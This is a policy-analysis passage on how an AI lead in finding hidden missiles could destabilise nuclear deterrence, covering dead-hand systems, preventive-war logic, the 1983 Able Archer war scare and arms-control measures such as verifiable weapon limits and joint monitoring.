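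A government that feared losing its leaders could let field commanders launch without an order. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) describe more extreme options, such as a "dead hand" that would fire automatically unless someone kept cancelling the launch. The Soviet Union designed a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation, though accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. A state could also threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which even a perfect missile defence could not prevent. Goldstein and Salib call these strategies extraordinarily dangerous because they make an accidental or rogue launch much more likely.

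Dispersing mobile launchers makes them harder to destroy, but in satellite images it looks much like preparing to use them. Winter-Levy adds that crews who drive faster to avoid being hit will have more accidents. Building more weapons is less ambiguous, but it takes years. If the leader could destroy 95% of its rival's warheads, however many there were, doubling them from 300 to 600 would leave the surviving share, r, at 5% and raise the number of surviving warheads from 15 to 30.

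An early nuclear attack would help the weaker side least. If 90% of the leader's weapons would survive, the same formula gives the weaker side a threshold of at least 90%. The weaker side would have more reason to attack whatever gives the leader its advantage, such as satellites or data centres.

Pruet and colleagues compare how gradual and abrupt AI progress affect the weaker side's incentive to try to cripple the leader's AI. If AI improves gradually as the leader spends more on it, the weaker side loses more by attacking than by living with the gap. But it may expect to lose more by waiting if AI will abruptly give the leader a decisive advantage. A government that believes it has time to respond is therefore less likely to attack.

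The second case resembles what Fearon calls preventive war, in which a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Suppose control of a disputed sea is worth 10 in total to the weaker state, with only 1 of that coming in the first year. If the weaker state fights now, it has an even chance of winning the whole sea, which is worth 5 on average before subtracting its losses from the war. If it waits, the leader can give it everything this year, but nobody can make the leader keep sharing once the leader is strong enough to take the rest. Waiting may therefore be worth only 1, so war looks better if those losses are less than 4.

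*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this kind of commitment problem creates a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. But a nuclear war would do far more harm to both sides than losing almost any dispute. The argument is more worrying when applied to sabotage or an attack on a few satellites, because a government might expect limited consequences and then fail to contain the conflict.

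### Which states would take risks with AI

Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, expects a state's confidence in its second-strike forces to shape how it uses AI. A state that is sure it could retaliate has little reason to use fast but unreliable software, while one that fears losing its weapons or leaders may accept the unreliability to react sooner. He suggests that North Korea and Pakistan might be more tempted to use such software than the United States, and that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons is consistent with this reasoning.

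Horowitz says it is too early to test this theory against evidence. If he is right, a country leading in AI that got better at finding its rival's missiles would also encourage that rival to automate its nuclear forces. A software error in those forces could then cause a launch that destroys the leading country's cities.

He expects the danger to be greatest while a technology is new and people trust it more than it deserves. Later they may trust it too little. For example, a better warning system could save lives by exposing a false alarm, but only if the officers on duty believed it.

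### What each side believes

Both governments act on what they believe the leader can see, and either may be mistaken.

| | Rival thinks the leader can find its missiles | Rival thinks its missiles are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader can find them** | The rival raises its alert, and the leader may fear losing its chance | The crisis looks calm, but the leader has a reason to strike |
| **Leader can't find them** | The rival accepts the risks of high alert for nothing | Both sides can afford to wait |

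A rival could easily miss a real improvement. Winter-Levy points out that a state can get much better at analysing data it already collects without building anything its rivals could notice. Exaggerated claims are also dangerous, because they may persuade a rival to adopt launch on warning when its missiles are still safe.

A leader that doubts its information about a rival's weapons may be less willing to strike first. Nikita Lalwani asked on the same podcast whether a president would believe an AI system that reported, with certainty, the location of all of China's nuclear weapons. Nobody could rehearse the attack on the real targets. Intelligence officers could check some of the reported launcher locations, but even if 300 independent checks in a row found a launcher, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. Showing that it was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks in a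 row without an error. These checks would also never reveal a launcher that the system had missed.

Doubt would restrain a president less in a severe crisis. Suppose the system predicts that 5% of the enemy's weapons will survive, but the president thinks there is one chance in five that the enemy has fooled it and half will survive. On average, the president would expect 14% to survive. With c at zero, waiting would look better if the chance of war were 10%, but striking would look better if it were 30%.

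### Able Archer

Historians often study the autumn of 1983 to learn whether fear of a first strike could start a nuclear war. The United States was about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet leaders feared that the missiles could reach Moscow within minutes. Since 1981 the KGB had told its officers abroad to look for signs of a surprise attack, such as lights burning late in government ministries. It also had a computer model that scored Soviet power as a percentage of American power. According to an American review written in 1990, the score had fallen to 45 by 1984, and the KGB regarded anything below 40 as dangerously weak.

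In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised switching from conventional to nuclear war. During the exercise the Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised his commander not to raise the American alert in response. The exercise ended on November 11 without a clash.

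People still dispute how dangerous the war scare was. An American intelligence estimate in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. In the 1990 review, a board that advised the president on intelligence disagreed and said the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger" without meaning to. The historian Simon Miles, who worked in Eastern European archives, argues that Soviet leaders never expected an attack and that the war scare is largely a myth.

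Even the more alarming account doesn't show that Moscow had decided to strike, so the case is weak evidence that mutual fear alone can start a nuclear war. It is better evidence that seeing a rival's forces can reveal little about its intentions. American intelligence detected the aircraft on alert but could not tell whether the Soviet Union was planning an attack or expecting one. Much of what Western governments learned about Soviet fear came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain. If Perroots had recommended a matching alert, he might have reinforced some Soviet officers' suspicion that an attack was coming.

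### What could make a crisis safer

A state with an AI lead that wants to avoid provoking its rival can try to leave more of the rival's weapons safe or make war seem less likely. In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), former arms-control negotiator Rose Gottemoeller proposes that nuclear states first declare that they will not target one another's second-strike forces, then support the declaration with verifiable limits.

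She expects the United States, Russia and China to lose their concealment at about the same time, in 20 to 25 years, which would give each of them a reason to negotiate. An AI lead could remove that reason. The leader would be giving up an advantage its rival lacked, and might want something else in return, such as limits on the number of the rival's missiles.

A ban on tracking would also be very hard to check. From outside, a computer searching satellite images for missile launchers looks the same as one counting cargo ships. Limits on weapons are easier to verify, and they protect hidden forces because an attacker may need dozens of warheads for each moving launcher. Limits on interceptors would help too, since missile defence makes an attacker less afraid of the few missiles that survive its strike.

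Monitoring can reduce false alarms if both sides take part. Schelling suggested that the richer side might pay to improve the other's warning system, because it would also suffer from the other's mistakes. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, a reprint of a 1960 essay, argues that cooperating with a potential enemy in this way can be part of a serious military policy. Russia and the United States briefly tried joint monitoring at the end of 1999, when Russian officers sat with Americans in Colorado and watched for missile launches in case the change of date confused their computers. The two governments also agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but never did.

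Sharing data does not determine how long a government will wait before acting on an alarm. Schelling noted that the other side can't observe this wait, so an agreement on it would be hard to enforce. A promise to keep people in control is hard to enforce for the same reason. In November 2024 President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans rather than AI should control the use of nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks such promises could reduce the risk from software errors, but he expects the states most worried about their second-strike forces to be the least willing to make them.

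Governments can show restraint more convincingly by giving up weapons that shorten a rival's time to decide. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy the American Pershing II missiles and a larger number of Soviet missiles, with inspectors present. A state with an AI lead could offer similar limits on fast missiles near its rival's borders. It would lose some ability to attack by surprise, but its rival would have more time to check whether an alarm was false.
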